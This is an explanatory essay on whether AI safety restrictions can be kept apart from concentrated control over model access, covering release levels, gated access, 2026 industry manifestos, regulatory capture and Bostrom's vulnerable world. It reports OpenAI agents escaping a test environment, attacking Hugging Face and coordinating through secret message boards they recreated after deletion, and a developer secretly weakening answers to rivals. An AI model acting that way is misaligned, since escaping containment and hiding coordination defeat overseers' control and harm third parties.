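# AI safety and control over access: whether the two can be separated, and what follows for democracy

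## What is being restricted, by whom, and from whom

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest general capability at a given time. Few organisations can build one, because training takes enormous amounts of data, computing power and money. Those that can must decide who else may use the model and on what terms. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind often withhold part of a model and give safety as a reason. For example, a model that can help a bank find flaws in its software can also help a thief find them. In June 2026 the US government also ordered a restriction. Critics answer that such restrictions, whatever the motive, leave a powerful technology under the control of a few companies and agencies. Much of the dispute is about whether safety is possible without this concentration of control.

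A safety measure is a rule or technical limit adopted to make harm from an AI model less likely or less severe. Access control means deciding which people or organisations may use, study, modify or hold a model, and it is centralised when one or a few companies or agencies decide for everyone else. The two overlap, but each can exist without the other. A developer can train a model to refuse every request for help with a nerve agent, a safety measure that excludes nobody from using the model. A developer can also control access for reasons unrelated to safety, for example by turning away a competitor as a customer.

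### Degrees of access

The main thing a developer releases or withholds is the file of a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and everyone else has to send requests to someone who can. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from systems whose existence may be secret to systems whose training data and code are open to all, and places releases from 2018 to 2022 along that range. Language models with fewer than six billion weights were mostly towards the open end, and more powerful ones, especially those of large companies, were mostly towards the closed end. This pattern may reflect greater caution about greater risks, but large companies also had the means to build powerful models and commercial reasons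 to keep them to themselves.

Four degrees are enough to follow the present arguments.

| Degree of access | Who can observe what people do with the model | Who can alter it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer; outsiders learn only what it discloses | The developer's staff | The developer |
| Approved partners (gated release) | The developer, if the model stays on its servers | The developer | The developer, on the same condition |
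| Public interface, free or paid | The developer, through its logs | The developer; users only in ways it permits | The developer |
| Open weights | Nobody but each user | Anyone with the file and the hardware | Nobody, once copies exist |

Stix and Pistillo (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced systems to run inside the companies that build them before anyone outside can use them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe what staff can do that customers cannot. Companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An employee may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions, and the model itself may have access to the company's code and permission to start training runs. Regulators can learn about a public product from users' complaints, press coverage and outside tests, but they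 have no comparable sources for an internal one.

By January 2026, the law only partly covered developers' internal use of their AI systems. California and New York had passed statutes that mention internal use, but neither defined how extensive that use must be. The European Union's AI Act appeared to cover it, with an exemption for scientific research. A bill before the US Congress would have applied only after a company released a system externally. A restriction on public access therefore does not limit the developer's own access unless the rule also covers it.

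Gated release gives access to organisations that the developer or a government has approved. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to all users but offered Claude Mythos 5 only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for selected organisations, as The Tech Outlook reported in *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The developer can enforce such a restriction while the model stays on its own servers. Once it sends out the files, the restriction depends on every recipient keeping them private. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues recount in *Democratising AI* (2023) that Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to academic researchers and others case by case in 2023, and that the weights were on a public file-sharing network a week later. Solaiman still considered gating a useful barrier, while noting that whoever controls access continues to make decisions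 that concentrate power.

With a public interface, people type into a web page or connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API). The developer can log, filter and limit requests, and close accounts. It can also end the service for everyone at once. On the evening of 12 June 2026, the programmer Simon Willison was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. His published log shows a reply at 18:57:59 Pacific time and an error message at 18:59:00 (Willison, 2026).

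The opposing camps agree that developers cannot take back open weights after releasing them. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending such releases, concedes that the weights leave the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote three days later that open-weights models are very difficult to guard or monitor and that nobody can withdraw them. But open weights are not equally usable by everyone. Solaiman pointed out that ordinary personal hardware is unlikely to run large and powerful models, so in practice people need to own or rent machines that can.

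### Behaviour, persons and authority

Someone who objects to "restrictions on AI" may mean a limit on what a model will do for anyone, a limit on who may use it, or the authority to set either limit.

A developer can often address the same danger by limiting either what a model can do or who can use it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the example of a company that does not want its language model used for medical diagnosis. The company could remove medical text from the training data, which would make the model worse at diagnosis for everyone, including doctors. Or it could leave the model unchanged, vet its customers and refuse those who intend to use it for diagnosis.

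Both options are forms of what Shevlane called structured access. The developer keeps the model and lets users interact with it only in controlled ways, to prevent them from doing certain harmful things with it and from altering or copying it to escape those limits. This is possible because a model's weights are both information that people can copy and share and a tool that they can use without seeing the file.

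Withholding selected information about a model is a poor way to control how people use it. Researchers at Microsoft, worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, published the model without the final piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online got the model's full output, and the others got no text at all. A cloud service gives the developer finer control. When OpenAI offered its GPT-3 models through an API, it sorted uses into those it considered generally safe, those it forbade and those it would judge case by case, and it could change the sorting later.

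Limits on behaviour are hard to separate from limits on persons because a user who holds a model's weights can retrain it until it stops refusing. Even the mildest limit on behaviour, one that treats every user alike, is therefore secure only if one party controls who holds the weights. Shevlane surveyed techniques for making a distributed model resist alteration and thought they would be hard to make work. Amodei's statement mentions newer work by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training methods that may make open models safer. If such methods succeed, limits on behaviour will depend less on control of the weights.

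Who has the authority to set limits is a separate question, as the events of June 2026 illustrate. On 12 June the US government used its export-control powers to direct Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. The order restricted who could use the models, and neither it nor the shutdown changed what the models would do for anyone with access. Part of Anthropic's public complaint concerned only authority. The company wrote that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process, and that this order did not meet that standard.

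Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access centralises power in developers, and answered that others could hold the authority. Governments or independent civil society bodies could set the standards for access, or a shared repository could host many developers' models and decide access to each. When he proposed this in 2022, companies still made these decisions in practice. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) treats the earlier release schemes, including Shevlane's, as decisions that a developer makes about its own interface. This is slightly unfair to Shevlane, but the paper's remedy is more specific than his. Regulators would administer tiers of access based on whether a user wants to learn, explore or do frontier work.

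Shevlane doubted that open weights would share out authority over how a model is used, drawing on a distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. People who download a model gain the freedom to use it as they like, but no power over how anyone else uses it. Open release therefore leaves nobody in charge of the limits. Supporters may well see that as a merit, but it is different from a community setting limits together.

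### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

The same confusion between using a technology and having a say over it affects the phrase "democratising AI", which companies apply to quite different policies. Seger and colleagues sorted out four meanings:

- Democratising *use* means making it easier for a wide range of people to use AI.
- Democratising *development* means helping more people to design and build it. More than 1,000 volunteer developers, for example, made the language model BLOOM, which works in 46 languages.
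- Democratising *profits* means spreading the money, through taxation, philanthropy or a binding promise by firms to give away part of any truly enormous profit.
- Democratising *governance* means giving a wider community influence over the decisions about use, development and profits, through legislation, public hearings or assemblies of citizens chosen by lot.

These aims can conflict. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from using an AI drug-discovery tool directly, and a malicious user could use it to find toxins. A public with a say might choose to license the tool to a few laboratories and make the resulting medicines available to anyone in need. Governance would then be democratic even though few people could use the tool. Seger and colleagues hold that governance takes precedence, because wide use, development and profit-sharing get their value from the interests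 and wishes of the people they affect. They suggest that a speaker who only means "available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility" instead of "democratisation". Their argument supports restrictions that a public has chosen, but not those that a company decides on by itself, even if they are wise. Three years later, *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) found that "democratisation" was still attached to conflicting goals.

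Meta combines wide use of its AI with concentrated governance. In *The Future is for Everyone*, its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promises free versions of the company's AI for billions of people. He has also said that he alone should not make decisions about superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human capacity, but he still controls Meta, as Khaosod English's *What did Mark Zuckerberg said in his 6,500-word AI manifesto?* (2026) points out. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta's independent board is to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether releases meet them. This may restrain Zuckerberg, but it gives users no vote.

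### The dispute of July and August 2026

In the summer of 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies argued publicly about access. On 14 July Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to test frontier models before release in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. On 24 July Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, came out for open models and rallied companies behind the open-weights letter, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, though Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with shepherding the letter and counts 235 signatory companies. In a statement on 27 July, Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. On 28 July Zuckerberg argued for wide access in the Wall Street Journal, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence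 as the great democratizer* (2026), and he published the longer essay on 10 August. Also on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for international tools that would let governments slow automated AI development if necessary. The camps overlapped, since OpenAI signed the open-weights letter and, as Zvi recorded in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also endorsed the petition. Amodei signed the petition, while his company was the only frontier developer not to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

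These statements reflect three views of how safety and control are related. The first is that safety restrictions turn into central control, whatever the people who impose them intend. The second is that some capabilities are so dangerous that someone must control access to them. The third is that careful design can keep safety measures separate from central control, and that the most important design choice is who holds authority over the limits.

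## The view that safety restrictions turn into central control

Critics of AI restrictions often suspect that the companies asking for them exaggerate the danger. Their case is stronger if nobody is lying: people who sincerely fear the technology write rules to make it safe, and the rules leave it in a few hands. Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, gave an early and full statement of this argument. Howard works at fast.ai, a group that researches and teaches AI. His reasoning comes down to five steps:

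1. A general-purpose AI model can serve almost any purpose, so nobody can guarantee that a person who holds the full model will do no harm with it.
2. Lawmakers who insist on a guarantee must therefore keep the full model from nearly everyone and leave the public with a restricted service.
3. The few who hold the full model can do more than the users of the service, and they can use it to build better models, so their lead grows.
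4. If AI becomes very powerful, a group with a large lead that nobody can check endangers everyone else.
5. Rules meant to make models safe therefore create a danger of their own, whatever the motives behind them.

### From guarantees to gatekeepers

Howard was answering *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models, an authority to enforce them, and licences to deploy and perhaps develop the models. He compared a model to a computer or a pen. He argued that a developer cannot make a general-purpose model that is impossible to use for harm, just as a manufacturer cannot make a computer that is unable to send a blackmail threat. The developer can only keep the model to itself and offer a narrow service based on it, as OpenAI did when it kept GPT-4 and offered ChatGPT.

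Howard expected insiders, who can retrain and study the full model, to build the next one faster than outsiders. He also expected popular services to bring in more data, which would further improve the models. Licensing would widen the lead, because a newcomer would need permission to build anything as good as the best existing models. He thought the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world.

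But Howard did not expect the restrictions to hold. Weights are easy to copy, so he predicted that people would get them by theft, bribery and blackmail. He also thought hundreds of companies could afford to train their own models, at perhaps $100 million for one like GPT-4. The rules would then stop the law-abiding public but not the rich or the unscrupulous. If hundreds of companies, many governments and some criminals all hold full models, the result may well be dangerous, but it is hard to reconcile with his argument that restrictions lead to control by a few.

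Training has since become much more expensive. Andy Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) puts the full cost of a new version of a frontier model in the billions. This cost, rather than safety rules, makes control by a few more likely than it looked in 2023. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) likewise suggests that concentration could be the "default path", because more capable models need ever more computing power, data and electricity, which few organisations can pay for. A licence could still widen a lead that money had created, but critics would have to show by how much. Howard wrote before any such licensing existed and could only predict its effect.

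Howard's argument also depends heavily on the word "guarantee." Regulators who accept some risk need not restrict every model, and the white paper suggests exempting models trained with fewer than about 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It also recommends government support for wide access to low-risk, high-benefit systems. Howard's reasoning holds up better for frontier models, however. The white paper advises against open release of potentially dangerous capabilities until developers can show that deployment is safe, which they may never be able to do if anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model.

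Howard added in a footnote that he had not seen this problem "mentioned or addressed anywhere", but the white paper's section on limitations warns that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies, that governments could abuse their new powers, and that companies could bias regulators who depend on their expertise. One of its lead authors has since pointed this out in reply to Howard, while granting that the paper should have said more about centralisation. As remedies, the paper briefly suggests institutional checks, advice from academics and civil society, and powers to act against abuses of market dominance. It leaves open where the authority should sit and how much power it needs, which are the questions Howard cared about most.

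He preferred to regulate what people do with models, through legal liability and a duty to disclose when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. He argued that developing a model cannot be harmful in itself, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The distinction between developing a model and using it has become harder to maintain, because a model can evidently do harm before its developer has offered it to anyone. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* (2026) describes how, in 2026, an OpenAI agent running in what should have been an isolated test environment attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

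### Balance of power as safety

Six weeks before Howard's essay appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) explained in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* why they feared the people who control AI more than the technology itself. They were responding to a public statement, signed by AI industry leaders among others, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They argued that the greatest risks in history have come from people who used their control of a technology to gather power and wealth. In their view, the industry leaders were best placed to do this, and the regulations those leaders proposed would strengthen their position. The three writers do not go through any cases to support their historical claim. They endorse precaution and ask whether a democratic majority anywhere wants such systems at all, but do not conclude that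 everyone should have the models.

In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg starts from a similar fear and concludes that everyone should have superintelligence. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer and more efficient than it is today. One person with superhuman skill in cybersecurity could break into almost any system, but if everyone had that skill, people would use it to find and repair the flaws. Safety, he argues, comes from this balance of power. He thinks the most dangerous course is for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however responsible their reasons.

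The signatories of the open-weights letter that Microsoft published in July 2026 make a similar argument about security. They say that closed models can also fail, that outsiders may be unable to detect these failures, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also argue that defenders need models of comparable ability because attackers will use advanced AI.

These arguments work better for some dangers than for others. In court, two good lawyers oppose each other before a judge, but in cybersecurity, equal tools favour the defenders only if they repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Zuckerberg allows for this by proposing that companies give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can protect critical systems early. This would give the government access that the public lacks, a modest form of the centralisation he opposes.

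Disease fits the pattern least well, because an infection can spread while defenders are still developing and distributing a treatment. For this case, Zuckerberg relies on controls over physical materials and faster approval of treatments, and would change strategy if harmful cases emerged. Casey Newton, the journalist who founded Platformer and whose fiancé works at Anthropic, objects that this approach does not address a harm too large to learn from, such as an engineered pandemic.

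Zuckerberg himself describes a case in which wide distribution would not be enough. An AI system that improved itself might draw 100 times as much intelligence from the same amount of electricity. It could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computing power. He proposes that Meta, other leading developers and cloud companies build enough capacity to keep pace with such a system, and reserve the large majority of that capacity for people's own goals. The balance of power would then depend on a few very large companies keeping that commitment.

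The personal agents that Meta plans to offer would spread the benefits of AI much more widely than control over it, because they are services. Meta promises a private mode in which it cannot read a user's information, and it intends to release some open models again. But people who use the agents in daily life would still depend on Meta for the underlying model. Howard worried about this same gap between access to the full model and access to a service.

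### Bad faith, mixed interests and good faith

Critics disagree about why safety restrictions would lead to central control, and each explanation needs different evidence. Critics who say companies invoke safety in bad faith to exclude rivals have to show what those companies believe and intend. Critics who say the motives are mixed have to show only that sincere believers and people who stand to profit support the same rule. Critics who accept that everyone is acting in good faith need no evidence about motives, but they have to show that the restrictions themselves concentrate control.

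The charge of bad faith draws on an old idea in economics called regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit at the public's expense. In the classic account, established firms do this by seeking strict rules, such as licences, that keep newcomers out. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked experts whether this was happening in US AI policy. They held 17 anonymous interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups, some of them European. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They asked interviewees what outcomes the industry wanted, then showed them a list of ways companies influence policy.

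Most interviewees feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none, the opposite of the classic account. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One thought this was not yet a goal, because AI developers still had to make their products commercially successful. Another thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. Most interviewees did not believe the industry had already captured US policy.

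Some of the interviews do support a milder suspicion. Agenda-setting came up as an important channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews. Examples included companies' own safety policies, which experts worried would become the template for regulation. The former congressional staffer suggested that a large company might want its existing practices written into law so that it could avoid further spending while its competitors had to catch up.

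Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), looked for regulatory capture in news coverage. Two researchers read each of 100 articles, 75 of them Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025. The team recorded 249 instances of methods that enable capture, and 11 recurring arguments that people used to justify it. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 per cent of the articles, and that it is red tape, in 15 per cent. The argument that AI is too dangerous for others to hold was not among the 11. The labelling involved a good deal of judgement. The two readers' first labels matched exactly for only 21 articles, and they settled their differences by discussion.

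Neither study can rule out bad faith in a particular company, but together they suggest that the industry worked mainly against regulation until at least early 2025. Incentives may have changed since. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, by the technology analyst Ben Thompson (June 2026), describes how OpenAI and Anthropic had lost tens of billions of dollars building models that open-source developers then imitated cheaply, partly by distillation (training one model on another's outputs). A company in that position has a stronger commercial reason to want restrictions than experts saw in early 2024.

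A stated fear can be true even when the people who voice it have a commercial reason to do so. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, described how a moral cause and a private interest can support the same law. Dwight Lee explains the name in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*. Bootleggers sold untaxed moonshine illegally, so they favoured a ban on Sunday sales of legal alcohol, which competed with theirs. Their financial interest might never have persuaded a legislature. But Baptists wanted the same ban because they thought it evil to drink on the Sabbath, and their support gave politicians a reason for it that they could defend in public. The ban passed, and the bootleggers profited without having to make the moral argument themselves.

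The two groups need not conspire or even speak to each other. Yandle wrote that industry and labour want regulators to protect them from competition and technological change, and that a well-built rule can do this while appearing to serve only the public (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 5093*, 2025). He later argued that social regulation lasts when "two distinctly different groups" demand it (quoted in Rick Reviews Books' *Author Interview*, 2014). In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), he called his theory "crude". The theory does not show whether a given law is good, since a ban on Sunday alcohol sales may enrich bootleggers and still reduce drinking.

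In AI, the people who fear a catastrophe would be the Baptists, and the companies that gain when rivals face restrictions would be the bootleggers. Thompson sees both in Anthropic. He believes the company is sincere about safety, and he thinks its safety arguments persuade people because it is sincere. But he notices that the resulting policies also suit its business. For example, Anthropic announced that it would keep all customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to catch misuse, and Thompson points out that such data would be very valuable for training. He also infers that Anthropic thinks nobody else should build frontier models. The company's own explanation, which he quotes, is narrower. Anthropic says it worries about speeding up developers who lack comparable safeguards.

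The model applies equally well to the campaign for openness. Many researchers and programmers defend open models on principle, and they have wealthy allies. Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, and according to Thompson, sellers of computing power get most of the profit when models become cheap and interchangeable. Newton observes that Zuckerberg's proposals closely match Meta's commercial interests. Legal protection for distillation would let Meta learn from its competitors' models, and looser limits on training data would help it against lawsuits from the creators of that data. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some companies that accuse others of regulatory capture. A profit motive does not refute Anthropic's argument for restriction if it does not refute Meta's argument for openness.

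Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and he describes many of the people who lead the big laboratories as thoughtful and serious. But he argues that "good intentions are not a governance system", and he thinks the companies' incentives are gradually giving a few of them control without anyone planning it. Anthropic briefly had a policy of secretly weakening Fable 5's answers to users who were developing rival models, and he was troubled that the company assumed the decision was its to make. He proposes a research commons with its own large computers, funded by public and philanthropic money, though he admits that it could not match the budgets of the largest laboratories.

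A well-intentioned regulator can also be captured. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how lawmakers responding to a sincere public demand for protection look for expertise and find it mostly in the dominant companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that such capture "need not be a corrupt" process, and that pressure could also come from outside the industry. Universities, lawyers, media companies and health care providers all have reasons to ask a central regulator to hold back technology that threatens their income.

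Matthew Petti, writing in the magazine Reason in September 2026, argues that fear of superintelligence leads regulators and company leaders alike to favour "an unaccountable monopoly", and that a ban on uncontrolled research would deprive the public of knowledge about AI and of the means to defend against its misuse. His main example is *AI 2027*, a pair of fictional scenarios. In the happier one, the US government forces all AI laboratories to consolidate under presidential control. But a fictional scenario is weak evidence of what people are asking for. Amodei's statement in July, for instance, called for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, a much weaker measure than a monopoly.

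Critics would need to compare how concentrated AI is under safety restrictions with how concentrated it would be without them to establish the good-faith version. Neither Konwinski nor Petti makes this comparison. Konwinski attributes much of the drift to the cost of computing and the movement of researchers into a few companies, both of which would continue without safety restrictions.

### Whom an obedient AI obeys

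A more radical version of the argument applies even to safety work that leaves access unchanged. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and much of it aims to make them follow instructions reliably. Rulers and executives have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, delay, leak or make mistakes. A perfectly obedient AI system would remove that obstacle. Progress in alignment could therefore strengthen whoever commands the most powerful systems.

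Amodei has compared advanced AI to "a country of geniuses in a data center", and Windows on Theory asks whether that country would be ruled by the company that owns the data centre or by the AI itself. The possibility that the AI would rule is the main reply to this variant. If developers fail to make a powerful system obedient, its power does not pass to the public, because the system may pursue its own ends. The owner's power also depends on what developers align the system to. A system that refuses its owner's unlawful orders gives the owner less power than one that obeys every command.

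Zuckerberg proposes aligning each agent with its own user's goals, within legal and safety limits, so that billions of agents with different aims check one another. Users would still be unequally matched, because Meta plans to auction extra computing power alongside its free versions, and wealthier people could buy more. Zuckerberg also reasons that if billions of people come to use and scrutinise these agents, developers will by then have solved alignment with individuals' interests. But people may trust an agent because it handles their daily tasks well, which is little evidence of how it would behave with more power or less supervision.

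Newton's main criticism is that Zuckerberg redefines AI safety as a question of how power is distributed, when the more urgent problem is whether anyone can control the systems. He points to the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack, which used secret message boards to coordinate hacking their way out of OpenAI's test environment and recreated the boards after the company deleted them. Newton grants that concentrated AI power is "terrifying". But a balance of power between people depends on each of them being able to control the AI that acts for them.

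## The view that dangerous capabilities must be gated

Zuckerberg's balance of power works only where defenders can keep up with attackers. People who want to gate certain AI capabilities, so that only approved users have them, doubt that defenders always can. They reason that AI may soon let one person or a small group kill a great many people, that protecting everyone else could take years, and that nobody can recall a model's weights after release. A developer who gives such a capability to everyone also gives it to the few who would use it for murder. They therefore see some limit on access as part of making the technology safe.

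Amodei uses biology as his example in the statement Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials. He writes that defence would take several years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. The open-weights letter says that broad access helps defenders. Amodei thinks the opposite is "at least as likely", though he does not claim to know that attackers will win, and he wants tests before release to settle the question.

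The case for gating is weaker for cyberattacks, since a software company can often release a fix much faster than a government can vaccinate a country. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei similarly writes that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage and the catastrophe could be far worse. An argument for gating that depends on biology therefore does not automatically extend to every capability that sounds dangerous.

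### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The general argument is older than today's AI models. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided drawing a black one by luck.

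Nick Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In Bostrom's scenario, scientists could not keep the secret for long, because others would discover it independently. A government could ban glass, but pieces of it would remain for years. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what happens would destroy many cities.

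Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting illegally, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks confidence that it is false would be unreasonable.

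Even if very few people would use a dangerous capability for mass destruction, wide access would probably include some of them. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. At one in a million, if a billion people had access to the capability, about 1,000 of them would be people of this kind. If only 1,000 people picked at random had access, the chance that the group included even one would be about one in a thousand.

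The same reasoning suggests that partly restricting access would reduce the risk only a little. Nobody knows how many attackers a catastrophe would take, so Bostrom spreads his guess fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of would-be attackers lowers it by less than a third of one order of magnitude, and he estimates that this would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Halving the number of people with access should have about the same effect, because an attacker needs both the wish and the means.

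Whether a gate can be narrow depends on what an attacker needs. Bostrom considers restricting materials and equipment a great way to reduce some threats, but useless when the ingredients are as common as glass. For biology, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that nobody buys their own machine. Shevlane's structured access applies the same arrangement to AI models. It can控 restrict access to a frontier model as long as training one takes scarce chips and enormous sums of money, but not once the model's weights are public or training at that level becomes cheap. Gating therefore mostly gains time. Bostrom considers this valuable because even a few years in which only specialists can use a dangerous technology would give others a chance to prepare more lasting protection.

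Bostrom himself thinks lasting protection against a cheap and easy means of mass destruction would require far more than gating. States would need to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began to prepare an attack. In the "High-tech Panopticon" he imagines, everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI software interprets the recordings in real time and passes suspicious ones to officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Bostrom adds that states would also need global governance strong enough to keep them cooperating where their vital security interests conflict.

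He says almost nothing about the downsides of such a system, partly, he explains, because they are already well known. He told Cherwell, the Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but describes what a general capacity for protection would require. Gating a few frontier models is mild by comparison, and if it works, it postpones the decision about harsher measures. But critics can fairly ask where the reasoning would stop if gating failed, because anyone who accepted all of it would then have a reason to support much more intrusive policing.

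### Anthropic's position on open weights

In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weights models. Kimi K3, a new Chinese open model, had come close to the performance of US frontier models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Because Anthropic had not signed the open-weights letter, critics, including the White House AI adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety concerns to defend its business.

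Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weights models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that a ban would address neither of his two main fears. His greater fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for permanent military superiority or for repression. The most dangerous model might be one that such a government trained in secret and gave only to its army and security service. His lesser fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will be badly aligned. He thinks open weights may well increase this risk, but that the ban would apply to legitimate US businesses and so would be unlikely to affect terrorists. He conceded that a ban would shield US AI companies from competition, but said that this had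 never been his goal.

He asked for three other measures:

- *Chip controls.* The United States should refuse to sell China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and should act against smuggling. China makes too few chips of its own, he argues, to train stronger models than US companies can.
- *Action against distillation.* Copying a model's abilities from its outputs takes much less computing power than training from scratch. Amodei believes that this can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the US frontier, though not past it.
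- *Mandatory testing.* Developers of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should have to test them for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

Anthropic proposes mandatory testing, chip controls and action against distillation. Only mandatory testing would restrict Anthropic as well as its rivals. The other two would protect its lead, though they could still be good policy.

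A testing rule could also have much the same effect as a ban on the most capable open models. If testers find that a model can help with a biological weapon, a developer that keeps the model on its own servers can filter and monitor its use, but one that wants to publish the weights might have to withhold them to comply. Amodei wants to use the tests to learn whether open models carry more risk and whether developers can reduce it.

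A national rule cannot keep people from downloading a model that a foreign company has posted. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that the Chinese government would need to take part. He thinks it might, because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. If China does not take part, a strict US rule would stop US companies from openly releasing dangerous models, but attackers could still download foreign ones.

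### Who would decide, and who would have to comply

In a June essay, Amodei proposed a testing system based on that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies US aircraft. Qualified outside testers would assess every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release only on those grounds, and the law would need protections against political favouritism. Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay.

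Hassabis would put an industry-funded body in charge, with a board that included independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices US securities firms under federal oversight. The body would set the benchmark scores that make a model "Frontier-class" and update them as models improved. Developers would at first submit models for review voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model from any country, open or closed, would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. Models below the threshold would be exempt. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he hoped to see the body at work before the end of 2026.

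This arrangement would give the companies under review considerable influence early on, because they would provide most of the money and help design the first tests. Hassabis wants the body to develop its own hidden tests later. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* doubts that foreign companies would submit to US approval, since the only incentive he offers them is access to the US market. China has called instead for a global organisation open to all countries.

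Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, prefers an international forum led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. It would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage to make them comply. The forum would deliberately join safety and control over access, because it would enforce its standards by threatening exclusion.

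The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for a way to limit how fast developers move, rather than a gate on access. A slowdown would restrict the signatories' own employers, while a gate mainly restricts outsiders. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes their explanation that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown, though Zvi points out that they did not call for an immediate one. The petition had 1,324 signatures when Willison described it.

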